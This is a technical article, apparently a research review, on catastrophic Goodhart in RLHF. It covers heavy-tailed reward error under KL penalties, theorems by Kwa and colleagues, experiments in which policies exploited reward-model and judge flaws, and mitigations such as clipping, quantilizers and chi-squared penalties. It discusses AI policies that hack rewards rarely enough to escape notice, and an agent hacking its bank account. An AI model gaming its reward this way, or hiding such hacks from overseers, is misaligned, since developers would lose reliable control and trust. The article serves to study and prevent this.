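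The limit is actually 1. A text with V outside the interval from −1 to 1 passes a high threshold t only if V itself exceeds t, which has a probability that shrinks like e^(−t²/2). A text inside the interval can pass through error, with a probability that shrinks only like e^(−t²/8), so nearly all texts that pass a high threshold come from inside it. The error there has a normal tail, so a small advantage in V matters more as t grows. At t = 10, a text with V = 1 is about 12 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. Texts near V = 1 are only 0.61 times as common, so among the texts that pass they outnumber those near V = 0 by about 7 to 1. At t = 50 they outnumber them by about 150,000 to 1, and the selected texts concentrate near the upper end of the interval.

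| Threshold t | Average V, error only for V in [−1, 1] | Average V, same error at every V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 10.0 |

A limit of 0 would be correct if the error inside the interval were subexponential, because selection would then barely distinguish between V = 0 and V = 1.

The main point of the counterexample still holds after the correction, since expected V stays below 1 at high thresholds instead of growing without bound. Removing the evaluator's error on the best texts can lower the V of the texts it selects. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Thomas and Kwa, mentions a realistic case of this kind, in which really good plans may be easier to judge because they include formal proofs that a computer can check. In the table, the more accurate evaluator gets more V at a threshold of 1, but at a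 threshold of 4, which about 2% of texts pass, it gets only a third as much as the evaluator that is equally noisy everywhere. The noisy evaluator does well at high thresholds because it overrates excellent texts as often as mediocre ones, and Kwa took this to mean that success with light-tailed error is fragile.

If the error occurs only when V is between −3 and −2, the expected value of V approaches −2 as the selection threshold rises, which is worse than picking at random.

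Expected V can go to minus infinity even when the error is normal with bounded variance. Suppose the error is zero for V ≥ 0 and normal with variance 4|V|/(1 + |V|) for negative V. The variance stays below 4 but rises as V falls. At a high threshold t, a slightly larger variance can raise a text's chance of passing by more than enough to offset the rarity of very bad texts. Expected V therefore falls roughly as −√(t/2), which satisfies the condition in Thomas and Kwa's further exercise without a heavy tail.

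### Value and error that are jointly normal

In May 2023 Thomas and Kwa linked a prediction market on whether someone would strengthen their results or prove something about dependent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. They call Goodhart's law "benign" if, as the threshold rises, U and V lose their correlation among the selected texts but expected V still goes to its maximum. It is "weak" if expected V stays below some level short of the maximum, and "strong" if expected V goes to its minimum.

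In their first case, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c. Write a for the variance of V and b for that of X. At a high threshold t, the expected V of the selected texts is approximately

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is the slope Cov(U, V)/Var(U) from the independent normal case, with the covariance included. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for the case where V has a larger variance than X. The covariance then cannot be negative enough to make a + c negative, so expected V grows without limit.

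With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope is 0.8 when the covariance is zero. It rises to 1 when the covariance is −0.25, because good texts then tend to have negative errors and need a higher V to pass.

The conclusion depends on the condition on the variances. With a = 1 and b = 4, the slope is 0.2 at zero covariance and 0 at a covariance of −1, where U and V are unrelated. At a covariance of −1.5 the slope is −0.25, so raising the threshold by one unit lowers expected V by 0.25.

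They also show that the correlation between U and V among the selected texts goes to zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance. Normal values above a high threshold cluster just above it, so U barely varies among these texts, while the part of V that U does not predict varies as much as before. V can therefore increase a lot even as its correlation with U disappears.

In their abstract, Majka and El-Mhamdi state more broadly that when goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. Kwa's counterexample contradicts this. Here V is normal and the error over all texts is a mixture of zeros and normal values, so both are light-tailed. If the two were independent, the outcome would be benign, but in the counterexample expected V stays below 1 at high thresholds, which is a weak Goodhart effect by their own definition. The outcome is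 worse in the variants that put the noise at negative V.

Joint normality is a restrictive form of dependence. It makes the error X a fixed multiple of V plus independent normal noise, so the proxy U is also a multiple of V plus that noise. The relationship between proxy and goal is therefore the same for ordinary and extreme texts, and a developer could estimate the slope from ordinary texts and rely on it at any threshold. The reviewer objected that the relationship changes once optimization reaches unfamiliar texts, which a jointly normal model cannot represent.

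### Heavy-tailed error concentrated on bad texts

The second case in the 2025 paper has an exponential V with mean 1 and a power-law error that tends to be larger when V is smaller. With one choice of its parameters, the chance that the error exceeds x is

Pr(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x³ − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

The chance that the error exceeds 2 is about 1 in 1,100 for a text with V = 1 and 93% for a text with V = 0.01. Over all texts the error has the tail x^(−3), so V and X each have the same distribution as in the earlier worked example of threshold selection. The only difference is that X now depends on V.

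| Threshold t | Average V, independent error | Average V, dependent error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.67 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.07 | 0.000008 |

With dependent error, the average V falls almost to zero, its lowest possible value, instead of returning to 1. At high thresholds a text passes almost only through a huge error, and huge errors occur almost only when V is tiny. Moderate selection still works about as well as before, and the correlation between U and V over all texts is 0.65, compared with 0.76 under independence. These correlations are a poor guide to the average V at a threshold of 20.

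Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that in this model a lighter error tail makes V fall faster. If the error's tail is x^(−2), the average V at a threshold of 50 is 0.0004, 50 times higher than with the lighter tail x^(−3). Their formula ties the size of the error to V, so when very large errors are rarer, they require an even smaller V. Other forms of dependence may behave differently, so the example gives no reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors in general.

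Developers could detect the dependence in this example without studying extreme scores. The average error is about 4 for texts with V = 0.01 and about 1.2 for texts with V = 1, so careful human judgements of a few hundred bad texts would show that the proxy overrates them. In the coin-flip example, the average error is zero at every level of quality, so developers could detect the dependence only by checking how the spread of the error changes with V.

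## Why a KL penalty does not stop heavy-tailed error

The 2023 theorems model optimization as threshold selection, which leaves out the regularization that developers use in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with later revisions, describes a KL penalty towards a reference policy as the most popular regularizer, found in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail to limit reward error if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward while its divergence from the base policy stays below any positive number. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with such a small divergence cannot noticeably increase average true utility. Neither result assumes that error is independent of true utility.

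### A higher mean for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 is about distributions over real numbers and does not involve a policy. Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and D_KL(P ‖ Q) below ε.

The proof builds P from Q. For a constant c and a level t above c, let q be the probability that Q gives to values above t. P gives those values a total probability of c/t instead. It scales all probabilities above t by one factor and all others by another, so the proportions within each group stay the same.

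Suppose Q has mean zero. Going from Q to P moves probability c/t − q from values at or below t, which average less than zero, to values above t, which average more than t. The mean therefore rises by more than (c/t − q) · t = c − tq. Since Q has a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

The ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, so the divergence has only two terms:

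D_KL(P ‖ Q) = (c/t) log( (c/t) / q ) + (1 − c/t) log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − q) ).

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is less than (c/t) · log(1/q) because c/t < 1. A heavy tail means that, for every a > 0, q is greater than e^(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) < a·t, so the first term is less than a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

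Raising the mean by c therefore requires a KL divergence of roughly c · log(1/q) / t. If t is ten times higher, the same rise takes only a tenth as many extreme values. Each is rarer under Q and so adds more divergence, but for the tail t^(−3), log(1/q) grows by only 6.9 for every factor of ten in t.

With that power law, which has a mean of 1.5, and c = 10, values above t = 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion under Q and 1% under P. These values average 1.5t, or 1,500, so the mean rises by about 1.5c, or 15. The first term of the divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷) = 0.161 and the second is −0.010, for a total of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ under Q to one in 100,000 under P. The mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

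The next table applies the same change to an exponential distribution with mean 1 and to a standard normal distribution. There the mean rises by about 10.

| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

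For the normal distribution, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence keeps increasing as the threshold t rises. For the exponential, log(1/q) equals t, and the KL divergence settles at one nat per unit of mean however high the threshold is. The tail e^(−√x) is lighter than any power law but still heavy, so the KL divergence still goes to zero, though more slowly than for a power law. It is 0.26 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0099 at t = 1,000,000.

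The value of c can also grow with t. For example, Kwa and colleagues take a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and raise the probability of exceeding t to t^(−0.8). Doing the same to the power law above at t = 10¹⁰ raises the mean by 150, with a KL divergence of about 0.0000005 nats.

Kwa's May 2024 forum post gives the example of an autonomous agent trained to maximize its expected wealth. Its best policy might be to behave normally nearly all the time but, with a tiny probability, hack its bank account or cause hyperinflation so that its wealth exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. The operators would gain nothing of proportionate value.

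### A small divergence and true utility

Theorem 2, applied to V, shows that if V is light-tailed under the base policy, its mean stays bounded for any bounded divergence and returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this by finding the distribution that reaches a given mean with the least divergence. That distribution is an exponential tilt of the base distribution, which multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(V/λ) for some constant λ and rescales. A continuity argument then gives the limit.

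A short calculation gives an explicit bound. Write Q for the base distribution over texts, P for the new one, and Q_λ for the tilted distribution proportional to Q · e^(λV). The divergence of P from Q_λ cannot be negative. Writing it out and rearranging gives, for every λ > 0,

E_P[V] ≤ ( D_KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^(λV)] ) / λ.

If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the logarithm on the right equals λ²σ²/2. The best choice of λ then yields

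E_P[V] ≤ σ · √( 2 · D_KL(P ‖ Q) ).

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) quote an earlier bound of the same square-root form on how much a choice made after seeing the data can inflate an average. They point out that this bound fails for heavy-tailed data.

The bound allows a gain in true utility of up to 0.55σ for the policy with 0.15 nats and 0.024σ for the one with 0.0003 nats. An exponentially distributed V gives the same 0.024σ at 0.0003 nats, but at 10 nats the gain can reach 4.5σ for a normal V and 12.6σ for an exponential one.

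These figures are ceilings for any policy at the given divergence, including one that uses all of it to improve its answers. The policies from Theorem 1 fall far below them. At t = 1,000,000 the favoured texts have a total base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Even if they were the best texts the base policy can write, their V would average about 8.9σ. They make up one answer in 100,000, so they could raise the mean of V by at most 0.0001σ.

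The bound only limits how far V can rise. Kwa and colleagues define heavy tails by the upper tail, so a light-tailed V may still have a long lower tail of terrible texts. If that lower tail falls off as t^(−3), applying the construction of Theorem 1 to −V can lower average V by 15 at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Their theorem as stated, with V returning to its base value, therefore also needs a light lower tail. Without one, we can conclude only that V gets no better. This matters in practice if the texts that fool the reward model are also harmful, since a policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers could do real damage at almost no divergence.

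### From numbers to language models

RLHF penalizes the divergence between policies, which assign probabilities to tokens, while Theorem 1 is about the distribution of rewards. Theorem 3 connects the two in settings with two properties that language models have. The chosen token fully determines the next state, because it is added to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof starts by reweighting whole texts the same way as the numbers earlier. It multiplies the probability of every text with a reward above t by one factor, and the probability of every other text by another. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of reward, which can be made arbitrarily small by Theorem 1.

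A policy can produce texts with these new probabilities by giving each token the probability it has in the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole text. The token divergences add up to the divergence over whole texts, so the average per token, which Kwa and colleagues define as the penalty, is no larger than that divergence.

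Suppose a single text has a reward above 1,000. It consists of three tokens, and the base policy gives each of them a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole text has a probability of one in a billion. To produce it 1% of the time, the new policy raises the first token from 0.1% to 1.1%, which adds 0.016 nats to the KL divergence. After the first token, it gives the second a probability of 91%, which adds 0.066 nats. After the first two, it gives the third a probability of 99.99%, which adds 0.069 nats. The total is the same 0.15 nats as before, and the last two tokens account for about nine tenths of it. Their probabilities change enormously, and each would add 6 or 7 nats if the policy always got that far, but it does so in only about 1% of its answers.

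Theorem 3 assumes deterministic transitions, so it does not cover environments with random outcomes that the agent cannot control. For example, an agent that buys lottery tickets with heavy-tailed prizes controls how often it buys a ticket, but it cannot make winning draws more likely. Its average reward per ticket is the average prize, whatever its policy. In 2024, Kwa left such environments as a possible next step. Agents that act in the world often face this kind of randomness, and he thought heavy-tailed rewards were much more likely for them than for chat models.

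### The corollary, and why it needs no independence

Corollary 1 covers the case where true utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. In this case, as the KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero, average proxy reward can go to infinity while average true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

Every sequence of policies whose KL divergence goes to zero loses its gain in V, but only some of these sequences have a growing proxy reward, and the theorems don't show that training would produce them. In their conclusion, Kwa and colleagues write that such policies exist "even with zero KL divergence". This is too strong, because a policy at exactly zero divergence is the base policy and earns the base policy's reward.

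Independence drops out because each theorem looks at one variable at a time. Theorem 3 needs only the distribution of U under the base policy. Theorem 2 needs only the distribution of V. Whether large errors fall on good texts, bad texts or a random mixture makes no difference to either. The coin-flip error that grows with the badness of a text, the jointly normal error and the elliptical distributions would all give the same result, provided U ends up heavy-tailed and V does not. The 2023 theorem on failure needed independence because selection above a threshold says nothing about V until one knows which texts pass. (Theorem 4, the paper's positive result for light-tailed error, does assume independence.)

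If V is also heavy-tailed, Theorem 2 no longer applies and the corollary gives no guarantee. When a commenter asked what expected V converges to in this case, Kwa answered that it could be anything: finite utility with infinite error, the reverse, both infinite, or infinite utility with error going to minus infinity, each at an arbitrarily low divergence. Saying more requires the joint distribution of V and X and a different model of selection. The commenter concluded that without independence the theory can justify almost any outcome.

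Kwa expected error to have the heavier tail by default, though this does not follow from the theorems. He reasoned that everyday proxies mostly work only as long as people notice and fix their failures, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high scores. Utility would then depend mainly on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are, and he saw little reason to expect an outcome to be good when its value had been overestimated by ten trillion points. He allowed for an exception where the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data.

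### An objective without a maximum

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the usual RLHF objective, E[U] − β · D_KL, has no maximum for any fixed β. The policies in the table above illustrate this for one value of c. With β = 100, the policy at t = 1,000 gains 15 units of reward and has a KL penalty of 15. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is still 15 but the penalty is only 0.03. Since a large enough t makes the penalty negligible, raising c can raise the objective without limit. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because it multiplies each text's base probability by e^(U/β) and divides by the average of that factor, which is infinite for a heavy-tailed U.

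An objective without a maximum does not determine what training converges to. A policy can raise it through catastrophic Goodhart, where the divergence stays small, or by letting the divergence grow and collecting much more reward. Suppose texts with a reward above 1,000 turn up regularly during training, their total probability under the reference model is 10⁻⁹, and β is 10. Giving them 1% of the probability adds 15 to the average reward and 1.5 to the penalty, a net gain of 13.5. Giving them all of it adds about 1,500 to the reward and 207 to the penalty, because the divergence is now log(10⁹) = 20.7 nats. The net gain is about 1,290. Any method that follows the objective uphill would favor the second policy, and could then raise the objective further by moving to texts with a reward of a million.

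Kwa and colleagues therefore expect both terms to grow without limit, which they consider more likely than a vanishing divergence. V could then go to infinity as well, but the example suggests this is unlikely. A policy that puts all its probability on texts with U above t is the base policy conditioned on U exceeding t. If the error is subexponential and independent of a light-tailed V, the 2023 theorem applies to this policy, and V returns to its base average. A divergence of 20.7 nats would allow V to rise by 6.4σ, but selecting for a heavy-tailed U does not tend to produce that rise. If the error depends on V, the result would depend on the quality of the extreme texts.

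### Where the authors still expect failure

Despite the missing maximum, Kwa and colleagues list three situations in which they think catastrophic Goodhart, or something close to it, is likely.

In the first case, the objective is s(E[U]) − β · D_KL, where s is a bounded function with an upper limit of 1. (The published formula has a plus sign before the divergence, but the argument needs a minus, since a plus would reward moving away from the base policy.) No policy can score above 1, and by Theorem 3 some policies come arbitrarily close, with a huge average reward and hardly any divergence. A policy that scores within δ of 1 has a divergence of at most δ/β. If V is normal, its gain in true utility is then at most σ√(2δ/β), or 0.14σ for δ = 0.01 and β = 1. This case follows from the theorems when V is light-tailed and U heavy-tailed. The objective is rather unusual, though, since ordinary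 RLHF uses the average reward without bounding it. Bounding the reward of each individual text, by contrast, prevents the failure.

The second is a cap on the divergence, or a β that the developer adjusts to hold the divergence near a target, which is common practice. Theorem 2 proves that V is then bounded. Kwa and colleagues add that V probably ends up near its base value, but they support this with a toy model, not a proof. In the model, an AI can adjust the true quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe each hack is. To gain reward without extra divergence, it makes its hacks more severe and offsets the added divergence by hacking less often or giving up quality. Once the average reward is large, giving up quality loses far less reward than hacking less often for the same reduction in divergence.

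Under a KL cap, a policy that exactly maximizes a reward with heavy-tailed error can gain almost nothing in true quality V. Suppose V is normal with σ = 1, the reward is V plus an independent error that exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for large t, and the cap is one nat. Using the whole nat to improve quality raises both V and the reward by 1.41. Using it on hacks whose error exceeds 1,000 lets the policy hack in 5.9% of its answers and raises the average reward by 89. At that point, more hacking would add reward at a rate of about 84 units per nat. Improving quality adds reward at least that fast only until V has risen by 0.012, so the optimal policy stops there. If hacks with an error above a million are available, it stops at 0.000025. The calculation assumes that training can find such hacks.

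The third situation is any maximization of the penalized objective, since E[U] would be extremely large. Here Kwa and colleagues rely on more general arguments that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy lowers utility, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources. Their own theorems do not imply this loss of utility, which depends on whether X and V trade off against each other.

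### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorem 3 proves that such a policy exists, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. In the worked example, the policy favours texts that each have a probability of one in a billion or less under the base policy, and reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a text that it never samples.

Recent experiments show how many answers small training runs sample. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Each run sampled 76,800 answers, so an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would be expected about once in 13,000 such runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected more than 19.3 million answers over 325 runs on coding tasks, which is still only about a fiftieth of a billion.

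Lyu and colleagues also measured how often a flaw must come up before a policy exploits it. Their judges accepted certain degenerate answers, such as a lone opening brace, as correct. Only 19 of the untuned policy's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, and control runs from policies without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns beforehand in a short round of fine-tuning. They computed each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step, by multiplying the rate at which the policy writes the pattern, the rate at which the judge accepts it, and the 256 answers per step. In their 36 main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In all 12 runs with an exploit, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure, and the policy had collected between 234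 and 804 rewarded examples of it by then.

These runs had no KL penalty, and their judges only accepted or rejected answers, so they are evidence about discovery, not about heavy tails. An example with a reward of a million may need fewer repetitions than one with a reward of 1, but the policy still has to sample it first.

However, a low initial rate of hacking does not reliably protect against it. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset much later than others, and a policy that hardly hacked at first could find the loophole and quickly come to exploit it often. Onset also changed with the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with the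 same setup. Their dataset covers loopholes that modest-sized models do find, so it can't show what happens to exploits with a base probability of 10⁻⁹.

A policy could reach the extreme texts in stages. In a sample of 76,800 draws from the tail t^(−3), the largest value is typically around 40. Training could first make texts that score 40 common, then search among their neighbours for texts that score 100, and so on. This can work if the extreme texts resemble those that merely score well, for example because the reward model overrates a feature that a text can have more and more of, but not if the extreme errors belong to isolated strings.

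The climb would not start at a low KL divergence either. At t = 40, raising the average reward by about 15 takes 2.2 nats, and at that divergence Theorem 2 allows V to gain as much as 2.1σ. The policies for which the corollary proves that V gains nothing are much further out in the tail, where a sampling method has no data.

Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure that produces such policies without any training. It picks the largest of n draws with a small probability and a random draw otherwise. For tails of the form e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1, they shrink this probability in proportion to 1/log n. As n grows, the expected value of the chosen draw then increases without limit, while a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded. This is the same mechanism as in Theorem 1, with picking the largest draw as the rare event. However, the procedure needs about a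 billion draws to reach texts that have a one-in-a-billion probability under the base policy.

They also trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies under a KL penalty with a heavy-tailed reward. Common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the heavy-tailed reward themselves. They took a proxy reward from a smaller model trained on human preferences, raised its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10, and kept its sign. This stretches the tails without changing the ranking of answers. A stronger reward model, which the training never used, provided the gold score. They fixed β at 1 and trained for up to 1,500 steps. With the stretched rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base, while the gold score rose at first and then collapsed.

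In a second experiment, an attack on a reward model produced the heavy tail. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned to send the reward model raw token sequences that left out the prompt and did not have to make sense. Training used eight answers per prompt and a KL penalty. The reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the KL divergence grew, scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. Training reached abnormally high rewards through ordinary sampling, though the setting was designed to make that easy.

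In both experiments, the KL penalty failed to prevent overoptimization, and the loss came as the divergence grew. This fits the authors' expectation that both terms increase, but differs from Corollary 1, where the divergence vanishes and V does not change. In the first experiment, the power transformation spreads the rewards out while β stays at 1, so part of the collapse may have happened because the penalty became weak relative to the reward.

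### Would anyone notice?

Most answers from a catastrophic Goodhart policy are ordinary answers from the base policy. With the policy at t = 1,000,000, someone who reads 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of seeing at least one that hacks the reward. In the first version of his May 2024 post, Kwa inferred that it might be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by observing only its actions. He also distinguished this rare failure from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees a good opportunity to act against its developers. Catastrophic Goodhart requires no such intention and no awareness of the situation, and the frequency of the extreme action does not depend on its chance of success.

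A commenter objected that for the policy to learn to produce extremely high-reward texts, training must have sampled some of them, so developers could have seen them. If a few texts had rewards large enough to change the policy drastically, he argued, it should be trivial to catch them as outliers. He saw one possible exception, in which a model that has come to pursue reward for its own sake works out how the reward is computed and produces the extreme texts without having tried them in training. He called that scenario much more specific and speculative.

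Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The objection is strong for current methods. Readers may miss one hack in 100,000 answers, but a log of the rewards would contain a value above a million among values that are mostly between 1 and 10. A run of 76,800 answers from that policy would also contain fewer than one hack on average, so sampling could hardly teach the policy to keep hacking at such a low rate, and any exploit that training can reinforce would be frequent enough to show up in the logs.

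Kwa's remaining worry was about future forms of reinforcement learning. They might optimize better, so that a model pursues the reward even in situations not seen in training, and they might be opaque, so that nobody could look for outliers in the rewards. He imagined an agent that simulates situations internally without producing a complete recorded attempt, but said he had no particular sense that the field was heading there.

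One recent method partly achieves the first half of this. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) train a policy to maximize the log-probability that its reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold, rather than to maximize its average reward. This gives rare, high-reward samples more weight in each update, and they report that it helps policies avoid mediocre solutions in tasks such as maze navigation and code optimization. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, the extra weight would presumably make the policy learn those errors faster. But the method still learns from samples that the policy has produced, so a developer can inspect their rewards.

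## Conditions and penalties that prevent the failure

Catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty requires a proxy reward with a heavy upper tail and a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the change in a text's probability. Developers can therefore try to prevent it by making the reward's errors lighter-tailed, limiting the reward's range, or using a stricter penalty.

### Light-tailed error under a KL penalty

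Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions under which the failure does not occur. It assumes that U = X + V, where X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U is continuously distributed. For each β, let π*(β) be the policy that maximizes E[U] − β · D_KL. Then expected V under π*(β) goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The best policy multiplies each text's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Because U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, they stay independent under the best policy, and each one's distribution is multiplied by its own factor and rescaled. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance s², this moves the mean to s²/β and leaves the variance unchanged.

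Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and β = 0.1. Expected V is then 10 and expected X is 40, so four fifths of the reward gain is error, but V still rises by ten standard deviations. The KL divergence of a shifted normal distribution from the original is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. That gives 50 nats for V and 200 for X, so the policy's total divergence from the base is 250 nats.

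The same reasoning works for other distributions. For any level c, the tilt raises the probability of a text with V above c + 1, relative to one with V below c, by a factor of at least e^(1/β). Texts above c + 1 may be rare, but their base probability doesn't depend on β, so with a small enough β they outweigh the texts below c. The argument requires X and V to be independent, because independence makes the average of e^(X/β) the same at every V.

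The printed theorem omits independence in both the main text and the appendix, although the heading above it and the paper's discussion include the condition. Without it the theorem is false. Let V be standard normal and X = −2V, so that X is normal with variance 4 and U = −V. Every printed condition holds, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has an expected V of −10, and a smaller β lowers it further. The failure is milder in the earlier example, where the error has variance 4 for V between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Expected V at β = 0.1 is then about 0.9, compared with 10 when the error has variance 4 at every V.

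The appendix proof doesn't use independence either. It bounds expected V from below by a sum that includes half of expected V, then assumes that half is infinite, which is the result to be proved. The theorem does hold if we assume independence and that the optimal policy exists for every β.

That last condition excludes exponential tails, which count as light under the paper's definition. Suppose X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal. The average of e^(X/β) is finite only if β is above 1. As β falls towards 1, expected X grows without limit (11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01), while expected V only approaches 1. For β of 1 or less, the objective has no maximum. Expected V also settled at 1 under the 2023 model's selection above a threshold, with the same two distributions. Theorem 4 applies only if the proxy reward's tail falls faster than every exponential.

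Theorem 4 also describes a limit that real training will not approach. In the example with β = 0.1, the average reward of 50 is 22 standard deviations above the base policy's average, and the base policy has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of producing a reward at least that high. No sample could show whether the distribution is still normal that far out. The scale is more realistic at β = 1, where the KL divergence from the base policy is only 2.5 nats and V rises by one standard deviation.

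### Rewards with a limited range

A language model's reward always has a maximum, so it can only be "effectively" heavy-tailed, and Theorem 1 never applies to it exactly. Whether the maximum matters depends on how large it is compared with ordinary rewards.

If all rewards lie in an interval of width w, a policy with divergence D can raise the average reward by at most w · √(D/2), so the possible gain goes to zero as D does. This follows from the bound on average true utility used for Theorem 2, combined with a standard inequality for bounded variables. For rewards between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can add at most 0.024. For rewards in an interval of width one million, the bound at the same divergence is about 12,000, which is too loose to be useful.

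A lower cap on the reward restrains the policy more. Suppose the reward follows a power law with tail x^(−3) and mean 1.5, and a developer lowers every reward above the cap to the cap. A policy can then gain reward by more often writing texts that score at the cap. Raising the average reward by 5 in this way takes 3.4 nats of KL divergence with a cap of 10, 0.50 nats with a cap of 100 and 0.07 nats with a cap of 1,000, so the cap of 1,000 hardly restrains the policy.

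Clipping also changes the result of strong optimization. If β is close to zero, the optimal policy for a clipped reward is the base policy restricted to texts that reach the cap, because those texts all get the same reward. This is the 2023 model of threshold selection, with the cap as the threshold. In its worked example, where V was exponential with mean 1 and the error followed the power law, a cap of 7 would give an average V of 3.67, while a cap of 50 would give 1.07, almost no gain. A well-placed cap keeps the optimizer away from the region where error dominates, but a developer who cannot observe V has little information for choosing one.

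Kwa and colleagues regard clipping rewards as acceptable when the score is not really what the designer wants, as in Atari research, where each change in score is commonly clipped to between −1 and 1. They consider clipping harmful for a stock-trading agent, because profit is its true objective and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give the agent no incentive to account for the size of gains and losses beyond the clipping limits.

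Suppose a trade gains 1% with a probability of 98% and loses 90% with a probability of 2%. On average it loses 0.82%. If the developer clips rewards at plus and minus 1%, the average reward becomes +0.96%, and the agent learns to make the trade as often as possible. The clipping creates this error, which is consistent with the warning by Kwa and colleagues that transforming an unbounded reward can cause misspecification.

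Pass/fail rewards, such as the accept-or-reject judgements in the 2026 experiments by Lyu and colleagues, have a range of 1, so the failure theorem does not apply to them. Bad answers can still pass, and in some runs of those experiments the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge.

### A cap on how much likelier a text can become

The policies of Theorem 1 make extreme texts much more likely than they are under the base policy. In the running example, texts above t become 10 million times as likely at t = 1,000 and 10 trillion times as likely at t = 1,000,000. A rule that no text may become more than k times as likely as under the base policy would forbid both policies for any k below 10 million.

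Write π₀ for the base policy and π for the new one. If π(x) ≤ k · π₀(x) for every text x, then

E_π[|X|] = Σ π(x)|X(x)| ≤ k · Σ π₀(x)|X(x)| = k · E_π₀[|X|].

The average size of the error can grow at most k-fold. This holds whenever that average is finite under the base policy, even if the error is heavy-tailed or X and V are dependent. The same limit applies to the rate of harmful outputs. If the base policy writes a dangerous text once in a million answers, a policy with k = 100 writes one at most once in 10,000.

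The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method of this kind, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's answers by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction 1/k, which makes each of those answers exactly k times as likely. This is again threshold selection, but with a fixed limit on its strength, and no other policy within the cap has a higher average proxy reward.

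In 2024, Kwa suggested capping the odds ratio and expected this to leave the policy with positive utility. That result follows from the 2023 no-harm guarantee if error and true utility are independent, but it can fail otherwise. In the earlier coin-flip example, where a random error grows as texts get worse, keeping the top 4% (k of about 23) gives an average V of −1.3, below the base policy's average of 0.

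The cap also has to apply to whole texts. If each token could become up to 1.1 times as likely, a 200-token text could become about 190 million times as likely, because the ratios multiply.

### What the chi-squared divergence adds

A less rigid alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π₀[ (π/π₀ − 1)² ].

KL divergence adds the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ for each text the new policy generates, while chi-squared divergence adds the ratio itself. The next table shows both divergences for the power law in the running example, where each policy raises the average reward by about 15.

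| t | Largest ratio of new to old probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁵ | 1.06 | 10,000 |
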